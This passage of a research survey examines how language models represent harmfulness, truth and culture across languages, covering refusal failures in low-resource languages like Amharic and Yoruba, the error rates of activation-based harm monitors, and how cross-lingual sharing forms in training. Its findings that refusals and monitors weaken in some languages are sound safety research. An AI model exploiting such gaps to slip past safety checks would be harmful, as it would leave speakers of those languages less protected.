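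Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harmfulness itself is worse in languages with fewer resources. Their experiment doesn't fully establish this, because they trained no probes in the target languages. In the test with similar wording, they also read Qwen's activations at layer 23 of 28, because that layer worked best for English. A layer that late may be more language-specific than layer 15, which Aziz and colleagues used.

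The training data could also make the gap between languages look larger than it is. The test prompts are translations of the English training prompts, so a probe that has partly memorised those prompts will do well in languages where the translations produce activations very similar to the English ones. This would raise its score more in Spanish than in Amharic.

Aziz and colleagues showed that the models can distinguish harmful requests from ordinary instructions in low-resource languages, and that engineers can use this ability to restore many refusals. They haven't ruled out weak recognition as a cause, because they didn't show that the models recognise harm as well as they do in English. Their classifier would probably make more mistakes on harmless requests that sound harmful, and testing it on XSTest would show how many.

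### Upstream, downstream and mixed failures

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, trained probes in each language on prompts matched differently. They took 385 harmful requests and replaced only the harmful phrase, so that a letter "inciting violence" became one "encouraging peace". They translated these pairs to cover 18 languages in four resource tiers, and tested Llama-3.1-8B and the two models Balani and Panda used.

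The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.85 in the top three tiers, which include Swahili. In the lowest tier, probes for Yoruba and Zulu approached chance in the late layers. The Swahili result suggests the models may represent harm better in Swahili than an English probe can detect. But the two prompts in a pair differ in exactly the words that express the harm, so a probe could succeed by detecting a word for violence. That wouldn't help with XSTest, where harmless prompts also contain such words.

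The near-chance results in Yoruba and Zulu suggest a more basic failure, since the probes couldn't detect even this difference. However, the researchers read the activations after the markers that end the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues had found that activations there reflect whether the model will refuse more than whether the request is harmful. Llama refused almost nothing in Yoruba, so its activations at earlier tokens may have encoded some of the harm.

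Ifebi and colleagues sorted the failures at each layer into three types:

- Upstream failure means that the signal of harm is too weak to trigger refusal.
- Downstream failure means that the model represents the harm but something suppresses the refusal.
- Mixed failure means that the signals of both harm and refusal are weakened.

In all three models, most failures were mixed. A few in the lowest tier were upstream, and none were downstream. The researchers conclude that the refusal mechanism works whenever it receives a strong enough signal. In many cases, a probe can detect the harm, but the activation doesn't lie far enough along the English refusal direction. If this conclusion is right, the model usually isn't fully recognising the harm and then failing to act on it.

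This is hard to reconcile with Qwen's behaviour in Amharic, where the model often failed to refuse even after Aziz and colleagues strengthened the signal. *Minionese* doesn't include Amharic, so the conflict may reflect a difference between languages. Its classification is also only correlational, because the researchers didn't change any activations. It also depends on a cut-off of 0.95 for the refusal signal. Adding the harmfulness direction in the languages with mixed failures would test whether the refusal mechanism is intact there.

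### How much of the English signal remains

Oppong and colleagues measured how much of the English signal appears in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Let *r*(English) be the difference in means between harmful and safe English prompts, and *r*(*L*) the same difference in language *L*. The retained share is

*r*(English) · *r*(*L*) / |*r*(English)|²

This share equals the cosine similarity multiplied by the ratio of the lengths, so it reflects both a change of direction and a loss of strength. At layer 16, it was below 10% in 11 of 12 model-language combinations, and sometimes slightly negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

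We can separate the two causes by dividing the retained share by the cosine, which gives the length of a language's difference relative to the English one. For Swahili in Llama, this is 0.273 / 0.463, or 0.59. Across all 12 combinations, the ratio was between about 0.28 and 0.60. Harmful prompts therefore still moved the activations considerably in these languages, but mostly in directions unrelated to the English one.

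Differences between the safe prompts may explain much of this. The harmful prompts had the same meaning in every language, but the safe English prompts came from a dataset about prompt safety, the Twi ones from a collection of parallel texts, and the others from versions of Aya, a general-instruction dataset. Each language's direction therefore also reflects a different contrast in topic and style between harmful and safe prompts. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same harmless prompts in every language and found much better transfer in Swahili and Amharic. Recomputing the directions with translated safe prompts would show how much of the English signal is really missing from the other languages.

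### Answers that are neither refusals nor harmful help

A model may fail to refuse because it hasn't understood the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tests whether models can recover the goal of a request. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 99.2% of goals in English but only 10.0 to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. These models are less likely to recognise harm the less they understand of a request.

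A model can also refuse less often and give fewer harmful answers at the same time. In the same models, the share of answers with harmful content was 64.3% in English and 52.7% in the lower-resource languages, because more answers were unusable. The researchers checked 200 harmless answers in Chinese and Hindi and found that 40% were real refusals, while 51.5% avoided the language or failed in some other way. A model that rarely refuses in Amharic therefore may not give useful harmful advice in it, and its safety training may not work there even if few of its answers are harmful. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that several causes affect the success rate of attacks, and propose a statistical model to separate them.

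Detecting refusals is also harder in low-resource languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports that an existing multilingual detector had an F1 score below 0.70, while one trained on African languages scored above 0.90. In Aziz and colleagues' study, human annotators agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 92.5% of 600 answers in low-resource languages, but in 32 of the 45 disagreements only GPT-4o-mini labelled the answer a refusal, so the study's refusal rates may be somewhat too high.

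As with Arabic, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on harmful Yoruba requests differs between studies. Without steering, the model refused 43.5% of them in Aziz and colleagues' experiments, about 25% in *Minionese* and 1% in Faruna's study. The studies used different prompts and judges, so comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies.

A test should also check whether the model can answer harmless requests in the language. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) does this for Hausa by scoring helpfulness separately, on ordinary instructions written by native speakers.

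### Error rates for monitors

Developers who use a harmfulness direction as a monitor need to know how many harmful requests it catches and how many harmless ones it flags in each language, and AUROC gives neither figure. Suppose a monitor is allowed to flag at most 1% of harmless requests, and the scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width. The monitor would catch about 83% of harmful requests at an AUROC of 0.99, but only about 19% at an AUROC of 0.85.

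Real monitors show similar differences even in English. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared three supervised ways to find a harmfulness direction. All had an average AUROC above 0.96, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% they caught 61% to 80% of harmful prompts. A published safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 caught 30%.

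A threshold can also fail on new kinds of harmless request. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) chose thresholds for five monitors using broad sets of harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topics. The monitors caught 94 to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69 to 99% of the harmless ones. They still usually ranked the harmful request in a pair above the harmless one, so the clearest failure was in the thresholds.

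The same threshold can work differently across languages. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) gives an example using a model's stated confidence rather than its activations. With a single threshold for all languages, GPT-6-luna automatically handled 59% of English requests but only 36% of Swahili ones. Keeping errors within 5% required thresholds from 0.44 to 0.94, depending on the language.

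A few examples may be enough to set a monitor's threshold, but checking it takes more. A monitor that flags 5% of harmless requests has a 19% chance of flagging none in a sample of 32. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a developer would need to test about 300 harmless requests and get no false alarms. The test set should include harmless requests that sound harmful.

The test set should also reflect how rare harmful requests are. Aziz and colleagues chose their thresholds using equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and the steered models refused 12.7% of the harmless ones. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, a model with that error rate would refuse about 127 harmless requests for every harmful one it received.

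## Separating cultural content from the encoding of language

Most of the experiments so far depend on the assumption that a harmful or false text stays harmful or false in translation. That is reasonable for a request for bomb-making instructions, but less so for an insult or a breach of manners. An English direction can therefore fail in Japanese either because the model represents the same judgement along a different direction (a difference in encoding) or because Japanese speakers judge the same texts differently (a difference in content). Both differences end up in s(*L*), the language-dependent part of the direction, and the formula can't separate them.

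### A two-by-two comparison

Suppose we ask a model whether it is polite to eat curry with your hand. In India it usually is, but in Japan, where people use a spoon, it isn't. We can ask about either country in English or in a local language:

| | Asked in English | Asked in the local language |
|---|---|---|
| Custom in Japan | Impolite | Impolite (asked in Japanese) |
| Custom in India | Polite | Polite (asked in Hindi) |

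To compare directions rather than single answers, we would collect many polite and impolite customs for each cell and compute the difference in means. Comparing Japanese customs in English with the same customs in Japanese isolates language, because the labels don't change. Comparing Japanese and Indian customs, both in English, isolates culture, as long as the two sets cover similar topics. Comparing Japanese customs in Japanese with Indian customs in Hindi changes both language and culture, so either could cause a low cosine similarity.

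All this works only if the question names the country. If someone asks in Hindi whether it is polite to eat curry by hand, without naming a country, the language is the only clue to which one they mean. The best answer may differ between Hindi and Japanese, even for a model that encodes politeness identically in both.

### What translated and native data can show

Suppose English speakers label 100 statements about manners, and we translate the statements into Japanese and keep the labels. If Japanese speakers would disagree with ten of the labels, a probe that matched their judgement would score 90%, while one that reproduced the English speakers' judgement would score 100%. The dataset doesn't show which ten labels are wrong for Japan, so translated data can't reveal the cultural difference and can even lower the score of a model that represents it correctly.

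In an early large study, *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) machine-translated English datasets for seven concepts, including fairness, duty and harmfulness, into 15 languages. They computed a direction for each concept in each language as a difference in means. The directions were most alike in the middle layers. In BLOOMZ-7B1, the four languages with the least training data (Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa) had directions unlike those of most other languages, but Tamil resembled Telugu and Swahili resembled Chichewa, as we might expect of related languages. In LLaMA2-chat-7B, whose training text was mostly English, the English directions differed most from the rest.

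Xu and colleagues counted a direction as transferring if it sorted texts in another language at least as accurately as that language's own direction did. In the LLaMA2 and Qwen models, directions transferred mostly from high-resource to low-resource languages, while in BLOOMZ transfer was more balanced.

Every language used the English labels, so these results concern encoding (and translation errors), not values. The researchers acknowledge that cultures can understand the same value differently. For example, some connect duty mainly with individual responsibility and others with obligations to society. The researchers suggest that the mistakes an English direction makes in another language might reveal such differences. But with English labels, a mistake could just as easily come from weak encoding. Local speakers would need to label the same texts to distinguish the two causes.

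The translated TruthfulQA has the same limitation. Calvo Figueras and colleagues considered adapting the questions to each culture, but decided against it to keep the questions identical in all five languages. Much of the content is therefore still American. Of the 817 questions, 288 are universal (for example, why chameleons change colour) and 529 depend on place or time (for example, what it is illegal to do to a flag in the US).

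The models did better on universal questions, which fits the idea that universal knowledge transfers better between languages. But the other questions may just be harder, since the chat models also did better on universal questions in English, where no transfer is needed. Comparing the drop from English to Basque within each group of questions would be a clearer test. Even this test would measure little of what the models know about the Basque Country, because the Basque results would mostly reflect what they know about the United States when asked in Basque.

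When Japanese speakers write and label their own examples, the labels are right for Japan, but these native data differ from English data in culture, topics and genre as well as language. If a probe trained on English fails on these examples but succeeds on their English translations, the problem is probably how the model encodes Japanese. If it also fails on the translations, the content is the more likely cause, provided the translations are good.

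### The same harm in local words

Besides the literal translations, Oppong and colleagues tested a cultural adaptation of each harmful prompt in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers reworded the translation to sound natural in their community while keeping the harmful intent. For both versions, the researchers subtracted the average activation of safe prompts in the same language.

At layer 16, the literal and adapted directions had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996 in all 12 combinations of model and language. Like the literal directions, the adapted ones were nearly perpendicular to the English direction, except for Swahili in Llama. In a layer-by-layer comparison of scores on the English direction, the literal prompts generally scored higher in Hausa and Twi, but the adapted prompts did in Amharic in Qwen2.5. Oppong and colleagues conclude that safety failures come from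 both the poor mapping between these languages and English and the form of the prompt, because cultural adaptation had no uniform effect.

The high cosines are weaker evidence than they look, because both directions were computed by subtracting the same safe prompts, which came from a different source than the harmful ones. Suppose this difference in source adds 10 to the first coordinate of both directions, while harm adds 1 to the second coordinate in the literal version and subtracts 1 in the adapted version. The directions are then (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine is 0.98 even though the harm signals are opposites. Subtracting adapted harmless prompts from adapted harmful ones, and literal harmless prompts from literal harmful ones, would largely avoid this problem.

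Many adaptations were also small. In a Swahili request for help opening a fake bank account, the annotators only replaced "bandia" with "feki", another word for "fake". Because they kept the harmful intent, the experiment tests whether models recognise the same harm in local wording, not whether communities disagree about what is harmful.

Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. They measured activations but didn't change them, so they can't show that the weak match with English causes the models to comply. They suggest testing this with activation patching. Tokenisation is another possible cause, particularly in Amharic, where the tokeniser breaks words into so many pieces that it may distort the activations before the model processes the harm. The models' behaviour was consistent with the geometry. The average probability of a standard refusal was 1.05% for literal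 prompts and 1.15% for adapted ones, so on average the wording made almost no difference to refusals.

### Tests that vary language and culture separately

Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, built a dataset much like the two-by-two table. They filled different countries into templates for everyday questions, such as what age children start preschool. They then asked eight models about the US and a local culture, each in English and in the local language.

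On questions about China, the models scored 8.8 points higher on average in Chinese than in English. On questions about Indonesia, they scored 15.7 points higher in the local language, but on questions about Iran, they scored about one point lower in Persian than in English. Every question named its country, so the models did not need to infer the culture from the language. The gains suggest that some knowledge about China is easier for a model to retrieve in Chinese, which is a matter of encoding. Part of the gain could also come from the scoring, because the accepted English answers were translations and might not include every correct wording.

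The models' greater knowledge of the US outweighed the effect of the question's language. For example, when asked in Spanish, Llama-3-8B scored 74.5 on questions about the US and 58.9 on questions about Spain.

Ying and colleagues also looked at the most active neurons in two models. For each question, they counted the neurons that were among the most active when the question was in a local language, such as Chinese, but not when it was in English. The share of such neurons was usually higher for questions about the local culture than for questions about the US, mainly in the cases where the model also answered better in the local language. The researchers didn't switch these neurons off separately, so it isn't clear whether they produced the better answers.

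Studies of moral judgement can also separate the effect of the language a model reads from the effect of the language it reasons in. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) had nine models judge whether the narrator had acted wrongly in 847 English dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese dataset. They presented each dilemma in both English and Chinese and told the models which language to reason in. Changing the language of reasoning shifted the verdicts by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for changing the language of the story. A probe applied only to the prompt could therefore miss much of the effect of language on a verdict.

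The instruction for Chinese reasoning told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker, so some of the effect may come from that persona. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* shows that models recommended confrontation more often when they answered in English as a "native speaker" of another language than when they answered in that language.

A model that gives different verdicts in Chinese hasn't necessarily learned Chinese values. In Li and colleagues' experiment, nearly all the models judged narrators more leniently than people did on both datasets, and most became even more lenient when the story and the reasoning were both in Chinese. On the Chinese dilemmas, this moved their overall rate of blame further from the Chinese annotators' rate. The two datasets are also hard to compare, because the Reddit stories are mostly about family conflicts and the Chinese ones are mostly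 about conflicts with institutions.

### A direction for answering locally

A model may contain local cultural knowledge and still not use it in an answer. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered "green".

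They measured this gap with two-option questions about names, cities and customs in five languages. For each model and language, they compared English questions that began with a statement such as "I live in Turkey" with questions in the local language that didn't mention a country. Stating the country usually raised the share of locally correct answers by more than 10 percentage points, and by 68 points for Aya-8B in Bengali. Adding even one local word, such as the name of a dish, closed most of the gap.

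Veselovsky and colleagues then computed a vector for each culture in Gemma-2-9B by taking the difference between the average activations of prompts that mention the country and prompts that don't. They also tested each culture with an average of the other cultures' vectors. The table gives the percentage of locally correct answers, where guessing would give 50%.

| Culture | Language only | Average of other cultures' vectors | Own vector | Country stated |
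|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1 | 68.4 | 77.7 | 88.3 |
| France | 59.7 | 63.8 | 67.2 | 89.5 |
| Russia | 55.1 | 69.1 | 74.4 | 85.8 |
| Turkey | 56.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 91.3 |
| United States | 59.9 | 66.4 | 74.3 | 89.5 |

On average, the vector from other cultures achieved about 60% of the gain from a culture's own vector. The cultures therefore seem to share a direction that means something like "answer for the local culture", with the model inferring which culture from the rest of the prompt. One option was always American, but the vector doesn't seem to mean "choose the answer that isn't American", because it also raised the share of American answers for the US and produced a similar improvement in a test whose options each came from a different culture.

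The researchers also tried a vector based on the difference between a Russian prompt and its English translation, which is close to a language offset. It was less effective than the vector based on stating the country, so writing in Russian and giving answers suited to Russia are at least partly separate in this model. Using patching, the researchers located the choice of a local answer at around layers 23 to 30, whether the prompt implied the country through its language or stated it.

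### Culture neurons

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for individual neurons instead of directions. They applied the entropy method for finding language-specific neurons twice, once to Wikipedia text in six languages and once to a collection of proverbs, survey statements, literature and other cultural texts. They then removed the language neurons from the list of culture neurons. Across four models, an average of 56.7% of the culture neurons remained.

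Switching off a culture's neurons made the models worse at predicting text from that culture but had little effect on text from other cultures. In Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons that weren't also language neurons accounted for about 76% of this effect. Most of these neurons were in the upper layers, which roughly matches the location of local answers in Gemma.

However, each of the six cultures corresponds to one language, so only the subtraction of the neuron lists separates culture from language. A neuron that responds to German slang or poetry but not to encyclopedic German would count as a culture neuron, although it may track style. Testing the neurons on English texts about German culture would help. Namazifard and Galke found no neuron that all six cultures shared, and take this as a sign that cultural representations are highly specific. But their method selects neurons that are active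 for only a few cultures, so they could hardly have found one. The result doesn't conflict with a shared direction for answering locally.

### When to correct the difference and when to keep it

One argument for correcting differences in a model's answers across languages is that many questions have the same answer everywhere. A model that knows in English what percentage of the body is water should also know it in Korean. Most harmful requests should also be handled the same way in every language, so that users who write in Swahili don't get less protection. Li and colleagues extend this concern to moral judgements and call it dangerous to assume that a model expresses the same values in every language. In one of their examples, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. Given the same story, a model condemned the parents in English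 and sided with them in Chinese.

Language is also a poor guide to where someone lives. The emergency number is 112 in Spain and 911 in Mexico, so a model can't infer the right number from the user's Spanish alone.

In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) warn that making a model's representations of different languages more alike can cause "cultural erasure". They tested four ways of doing this on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model in six languages. Three involved further training, and the fourth added the average difference in activations between English and the other language to the model's activations. They measured accuracy on exam questions whose answers don't depend on culture and on everyday cultural questions. They removed the country from the cultural questions so that the model had to infer it from the language.

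All four methods raised the average score on the universal questions and lowered it on the cultural ones. One training method, CLO, gained 1.9 percentage points on the universal questions and lost 3.4 on the cultural ones. The corrections for truth described earlier might also lower scores on cultural questions. Ahmad and colleagues' method also moves activations towards English, and they tested it only on facts that are the same in every country.

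Han and colleagues found that steering improved universal knowledge most in the middle layers and local answers most in deeper layers. Steering separately at the two depths improved both scores but didn't completely remove the trade-off between them.

An engineer can state the country and ask the same question in both languages. If the answers still differ, the model probably has an encoding problem worth correcting. If they agree only when the country is stated, the difference came from different assumptions about the user, and it may be better to ask where the user lives than to force one answer on every language. However, Veselovsky and colleagues found that always stating the country made stories more stereotyped and more alike. Steering with a culture vector avoided most of this.

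For a monitor, local speakers and English speakers can label the same texts. Where their labels agree, a correction should make the monitor's scores match across the two languages. Where they disagree, as they might about an insult, the monitor should use the local labels, since aligning its scores with English would introduce errors. The paternity-test story is harder, because people may disagree about whether to judge the parents by their own community's norms or by those of the person asking.

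## How shared representations form during training and with scale

Most of the experiments so far used finished models, so they can't show how languages came to share part of a concept direction. One hypothesis is that a model first learns a separate representation for each language, such as one for "house" and another for the Spanish "casa", and merges them later. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, suggest that limited capacity causes this merging. In their view, a model without room to store every language separately represents each concept once and converts it into the words of a particular language.

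Researchers test for merging by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. The claim about capacity needs other evidence, because the languages' representations could merge for other reasons.

### Merging in BLOOM

Riemenschneider and Frank examined checkpoints of BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model. For each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", they identified the neurons in the model whose activity best separated sentences containing the concept from other sentences, and did this separately for each language. The overlap between languages grew during training, mostly in the middle layers. Eventually, any two languages shared about one-sixth of the 500 best neurons for a concept. Two random sets of 500 from the model's roughly 100,000 neurons would share only two or three.

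The researchers also took the neurons they found using Spanish text, set them to values typical of a concept, and let the model write without a prompt. At training step 10,000, it wrote mostly in Spanish. At step 400,000, it still wrote about the concept, but mostly in English. The neurons apparently no longer steered the model toward Spanish. English is the most common language in BLOOM's training text, so it may be the model's default. Neurons found using Swahili text never made the model write in Swahili, so this test provides no evidence of a separate Swahili stage.

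Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed grammatical features in BLOOM-1B at 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens of training. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once so that researchers can compare the same feature between them. They estimated how much each feature helped the model choose the right verb form. Some features that mattered mainly at 6 billion tokens were specific to English, such as one for the main verb of a sentence. Features that mattered later more often covered several languages.

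They then listed the ten most helpful features for each language and counted how many each pair of languages shared. Among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap was moderate at 6 billion tokens, dipped slightly at 55 billion, and was clearly higher at 341 billion. The model's features changed between the last two checkpoints even though its accuracy stayed about the same. Hindi and Arabic overlapped less with the other languages, and most of the Hindi overlap came from features for punctuation and brackets.

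The dip doesn't fit the idea that languages merge steadily. The crosscoder also can't show whether an individual feature came to cover more languages, because it computes a single activation for each feature from all three checkpoints together. For example, one feature responds to words for "boss" in five languages, but it was already as important at 6 billion tokens as at 55 billion.

### Patching across EuroLLM's training

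*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) repeated the patching experiment of Dumas and colleagues on 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model built for mainly European languages and trained on 4 trillion tokens. The experiment tests whether patching in an activation averaged over several languages can make the model answer with a different word.

In the original experiment, the language of the answer was also one of the source languages. Körner and colleagues fixed this weakness by excluding English and both languages of the patched prompt from the average. They also used 398 nouns translated by people and checked the whole answer, not just its first token.

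For most language pairs, even the early checkpoints produced the right word after patching about as often as they translated it unaided, or more often. Early in training, activations from English alone worked slightly better than activations averaged across languages when the answer was in English, but no better when it was in Chinese or Russian. An English-only stage therefore doesn't seem to have come long before the shared one. However, EuroLLM had already read about 48 billion tokens by its first available checkpoint, so an earlier stage with separate representations could have ended by then.

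How well a language connects to the shared space seems to depend on its share of the training data. Patching helped most when the answer was in English (50% of the data for most of training), less in Chinese (3 to 4%) and least in Russian (2 to 3%). With only three output languages, we can't separate the effect of the amount of data from that of other differences between the languages. For example, Russian nouns change form with grammatical case, and the automatic score counts a wrong form as an error. Native speakers who checked the answers found more such errors in Russian.

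Unaided translation, which covered more languages, was also better for languages with a larger share of the training data. It mostly failed for Swahili and Welsh, which are not in that data. Cantonese isn't either, but the model translated it fairly well, probably because it resembles Mandarin.

Some of the gains from patching come from changing which word sense the model chooses or whether it copies the source word, not from better translation. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and the dataset expected "attorney". The model answered "avocado" without patching and "attorney" with it. Patching also stopped the model from copying the French "tour" into English, so it gave the correct "tower". The "avocat" case supports the earlier suggestion that averaging over languages helps partly by resolving ambiguous words.

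### Copying before translating

Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, studied the period before EuroLLM's first checkpoint. They trained their own 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages, with half the text in English and no parallel texts added. They saved a checkpoint every 185 million tokens, up to about 37 billion, and asked the model at each one to translate 100 words between all pairs of languages.

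The model first learned to copy. By 9.5 billion tokens, it could repeat a given word correctly 94% of the time, but it also copied when it should have translated. Between 7 and 15 billion tokens, up to 56% of its answers were copying errors. Sometimes it copied only the start of a word. When asked to translate the German "irrtümlich" ("mistaken") into French, it copied the first token, "irr", and completed it as "irréparable".

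At around 11 billion training tokens, the model began to translate words that had no tokens in common with their translations. Copying errors then declined, though the model still translated only 32% of words correctly at the end of training.

The middle layers developed faster than these answers suggest. The researchers combined the first ten and last eight layers of the final checkpoint with the six middle layers of earlier checkpoints. The combined model reached 90% of the final accuracy with middle layers trained on 18.8 billion tokens, and 98% with those trained on 25 billion. The middle layers could therefore support translation before the layers around them could fully use them. This is indirect evidence for a shared space, because the researchers didn't compare the activations.

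### Where the timelines agree

| Model | Training covered | Measure | When sharing appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-language model, 1.7B | 0.2 to 37 billion tokens | Translation between words with no shared tokens | From 11 billion tokens |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 48 billion to 4 trillion tokens | Translation after patching | By the early checkpoints |
| BLOOM-560M | Steps 1,000 to 400,000 | Overlap of concept neurons | Grows during training |
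| BLOOM-1B | 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens | Overlap of grammatical features | Highest at 341 billion tokens |

The studies are consistent with models relying on surface features and language-specific neurons for the first few billion training tokens, and being able to share simple concepts between languages after some tens of billions. BLOOM-560M had probably trained on about 5 billion tokens by step 10,000, when its Spanish neurons still produced Spanish. At that point in training, the nine-language model was still in its copying phase. EuroLLM's checkpoints begin too late to show such a stage.

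The timelines differ on how long the merging continues. In the nine-language model, the middle layers had nearly finished merging by 25 billion tokens, while in BLOOM-1B the overlap was still growing at some point between 55 and 341 billion. Differences in method could explain this. Patching with an average tests whether the later layers can use the language-general part, g, while overlap also depends on the size of the language-dependent part, s(*L*). A model could have a usable g early in training while s(*L*) keeps shrinking for much longer.

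The models, languages and concepts also differ, so this explanation is only a possibility. Applying both methods to the same checkpoints would test it.

### Model size

Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. It recorded which features were active on a paragraph and on its translation, then divided the number active on both by the number active on either. The increase was especially large for languages with different scripts. If a lack of capacity forced languages to merge, we would expect the opposite, with smaller models sharing more than larger ones trained on the same data. However, Anthropic compared only two models, which may also differ in training data. The same problem affects the earlier finding that gaps between English and other languages on true-or-false questions were largest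 in the smallest models.

In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) compared several sizes of Qwen3. They grouped similar token activations from English and Chinese text into clusters, then measured how much the clusters for an English sentence overlapped with those for its Chinese translation. They used shuffled sentence pairs as a baseline. The table gives averages over all layers.

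| Model | True translations | Shuffled pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.039 |

From Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-32B, the sharing due to meaning fell slightly. Sharing measured without a baseline increased, but the baseline, the similarity of unrelated sentences, increased more. The capacity hypothesis predicts this small fall, but the fall could also come from the clustering, which found more detailed structure in the largest model.

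Differences between model families were larger than differences between sizes. Specht and colleagues conclude that sharing between English and Mandarin depends on training. This is plausible because GPT-2 learned almost entirely from English and showed almost no sharing. But the families also differ in their tokenisers and architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training data.

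### Two copies of English

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained models on two copies of English that differed only in their tokens. The word "bicycle", for example, had one token in the first copy and an unrelated token in the second. Merging the representations of the two copies would save as much capacity as possible in this case.

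The researchers added invented facts to the training text, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and controlled how often each fact appeared in each copy. They then estimated how much each text about a fact in copy B improved the model's answers in copy A, compared with a text in copy A itself:

score = 100 × (accuracy gained per text in B) / (accuracy gained per text in A)

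A score of 100 means the copy makes no difference, and a score of 5 means 20 texts in the other copy help as much as one in the same copy. The average over both directions was −2.6 for a model with 360 million parameters and −1.5 for one with 7 billion. Values just below zero probably reflect noise, so the models transferred essentially no facts between two identical languages.

Limited capacity therefore isn't enough to make a model merge languages, at least at these sizes and amounts of training. The languages also need something to connect them. When Gaber and colleagues forced matching tokens to share a fifth of the numbers in their starting vectors, the score was only 8.6, but it was 82.7 when the tokens shared half. Starting matching tokens with identical vectors also helped, but less reliably. Those models scored 78.6, because training moved the vectors apart again.

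The starting vectors of the two copies had a similar arrangement, and a linear transformation could largely align them, but matching tokens didn't have similar vectors. This may explain why Zhou and colleagues found similar arrangements in models that had each learned only one language. Similar text can produce a similar arrangement even when the languages are learned separately, but a direction from one language then has to be rotated before it works in the other, as in the corrections for truth.

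Real languages share digits, names and some words, and web pages often mix languages. These connections may be enough for a model to develop shared representations of simple nouns. Kallini and colleagues' bilingual models also transferred much less between languages with no tokens in common.

### Data balance and parallel text

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer models with the same architecture on different mixes of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. All the models used tokenisers trained on equal amounts of each language. The researchers then broke the models' activity down into sparse features and measured how evenly each feature was active across the five languages.

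In every mixture, features in the middle layers covered more languages than those in the early and late layers. The same pattern appeared in a model trained on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English. A shared middle region therefore doesn't require English or a dominant language.

This is consistent with the result that patching in EuroLLM worked better for languages with more data, because a shared region can exist in every model while some languages connect to it poorly. Harrasse and colleagues also found that tokenisation matters even when the data and tokeniser are balanced. The tokeniser often split Arabic words into small pieces, which the model reassembled in its first few layers.

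Their 4-layer models showed no rise in the middle layers. The researchers suggest that a shared region forms only above a minimum model size. But the 4-layer models were also trained on simple stories instead of web text, which could also explain the result.

Parallel texts might help a model learn representations shared across languages, because they place a sentence next to its translation. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (Leino and Tiedemann, 2026) tested this with four English–Finnish models of 1.4 billion parameters. Each was trained on 200 billion tokens, of which 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% were translated sentence pairs. All four training sets were 80% English and 20% Finnish, and all included some text from the same sources as the sentence pairs.

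The four finished models were very similar, whatever amount of parallel text they were trained on. Leino and Tiedemann looked for directions in English and Finnish activations whose scores rose and fell together across translated sentences. The correlation peaked at about 0.7 in all four models, far higher than in an untrained model or for shuffled pairs. In the middle layers of each model, close to 60% of neurons barely distinguished the two languages. The model with no parallel text had slightly more language-specific neurons (4,666 for Finnish, compared with 4,485 to 4,538 in the others). Leino and Tiedemann think parallel text may also speed up sharing early in training.

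The correlation measure allows for any linear transformation between the languages, so the score could be 0.7 even if the English and Finnish directions for a concept were different. Parallel text might affect that difference without changing the score. The measure also can't show whether more than two languages would benefit.

EuroLLM is weaker evidence in favour of parallel text. For the last tenth of its training, the developers replaced translations that mostly involved English with texts aligned across many languages. The model's translation then improved, especially for languages with less data such as Polish, Finnish and Estonian. Körner and colleagues attribute this to the new parallel texts. But the developers also raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34.4% and lowered the share of English from 50% to 32.5%, and either change could have caused the improvement.

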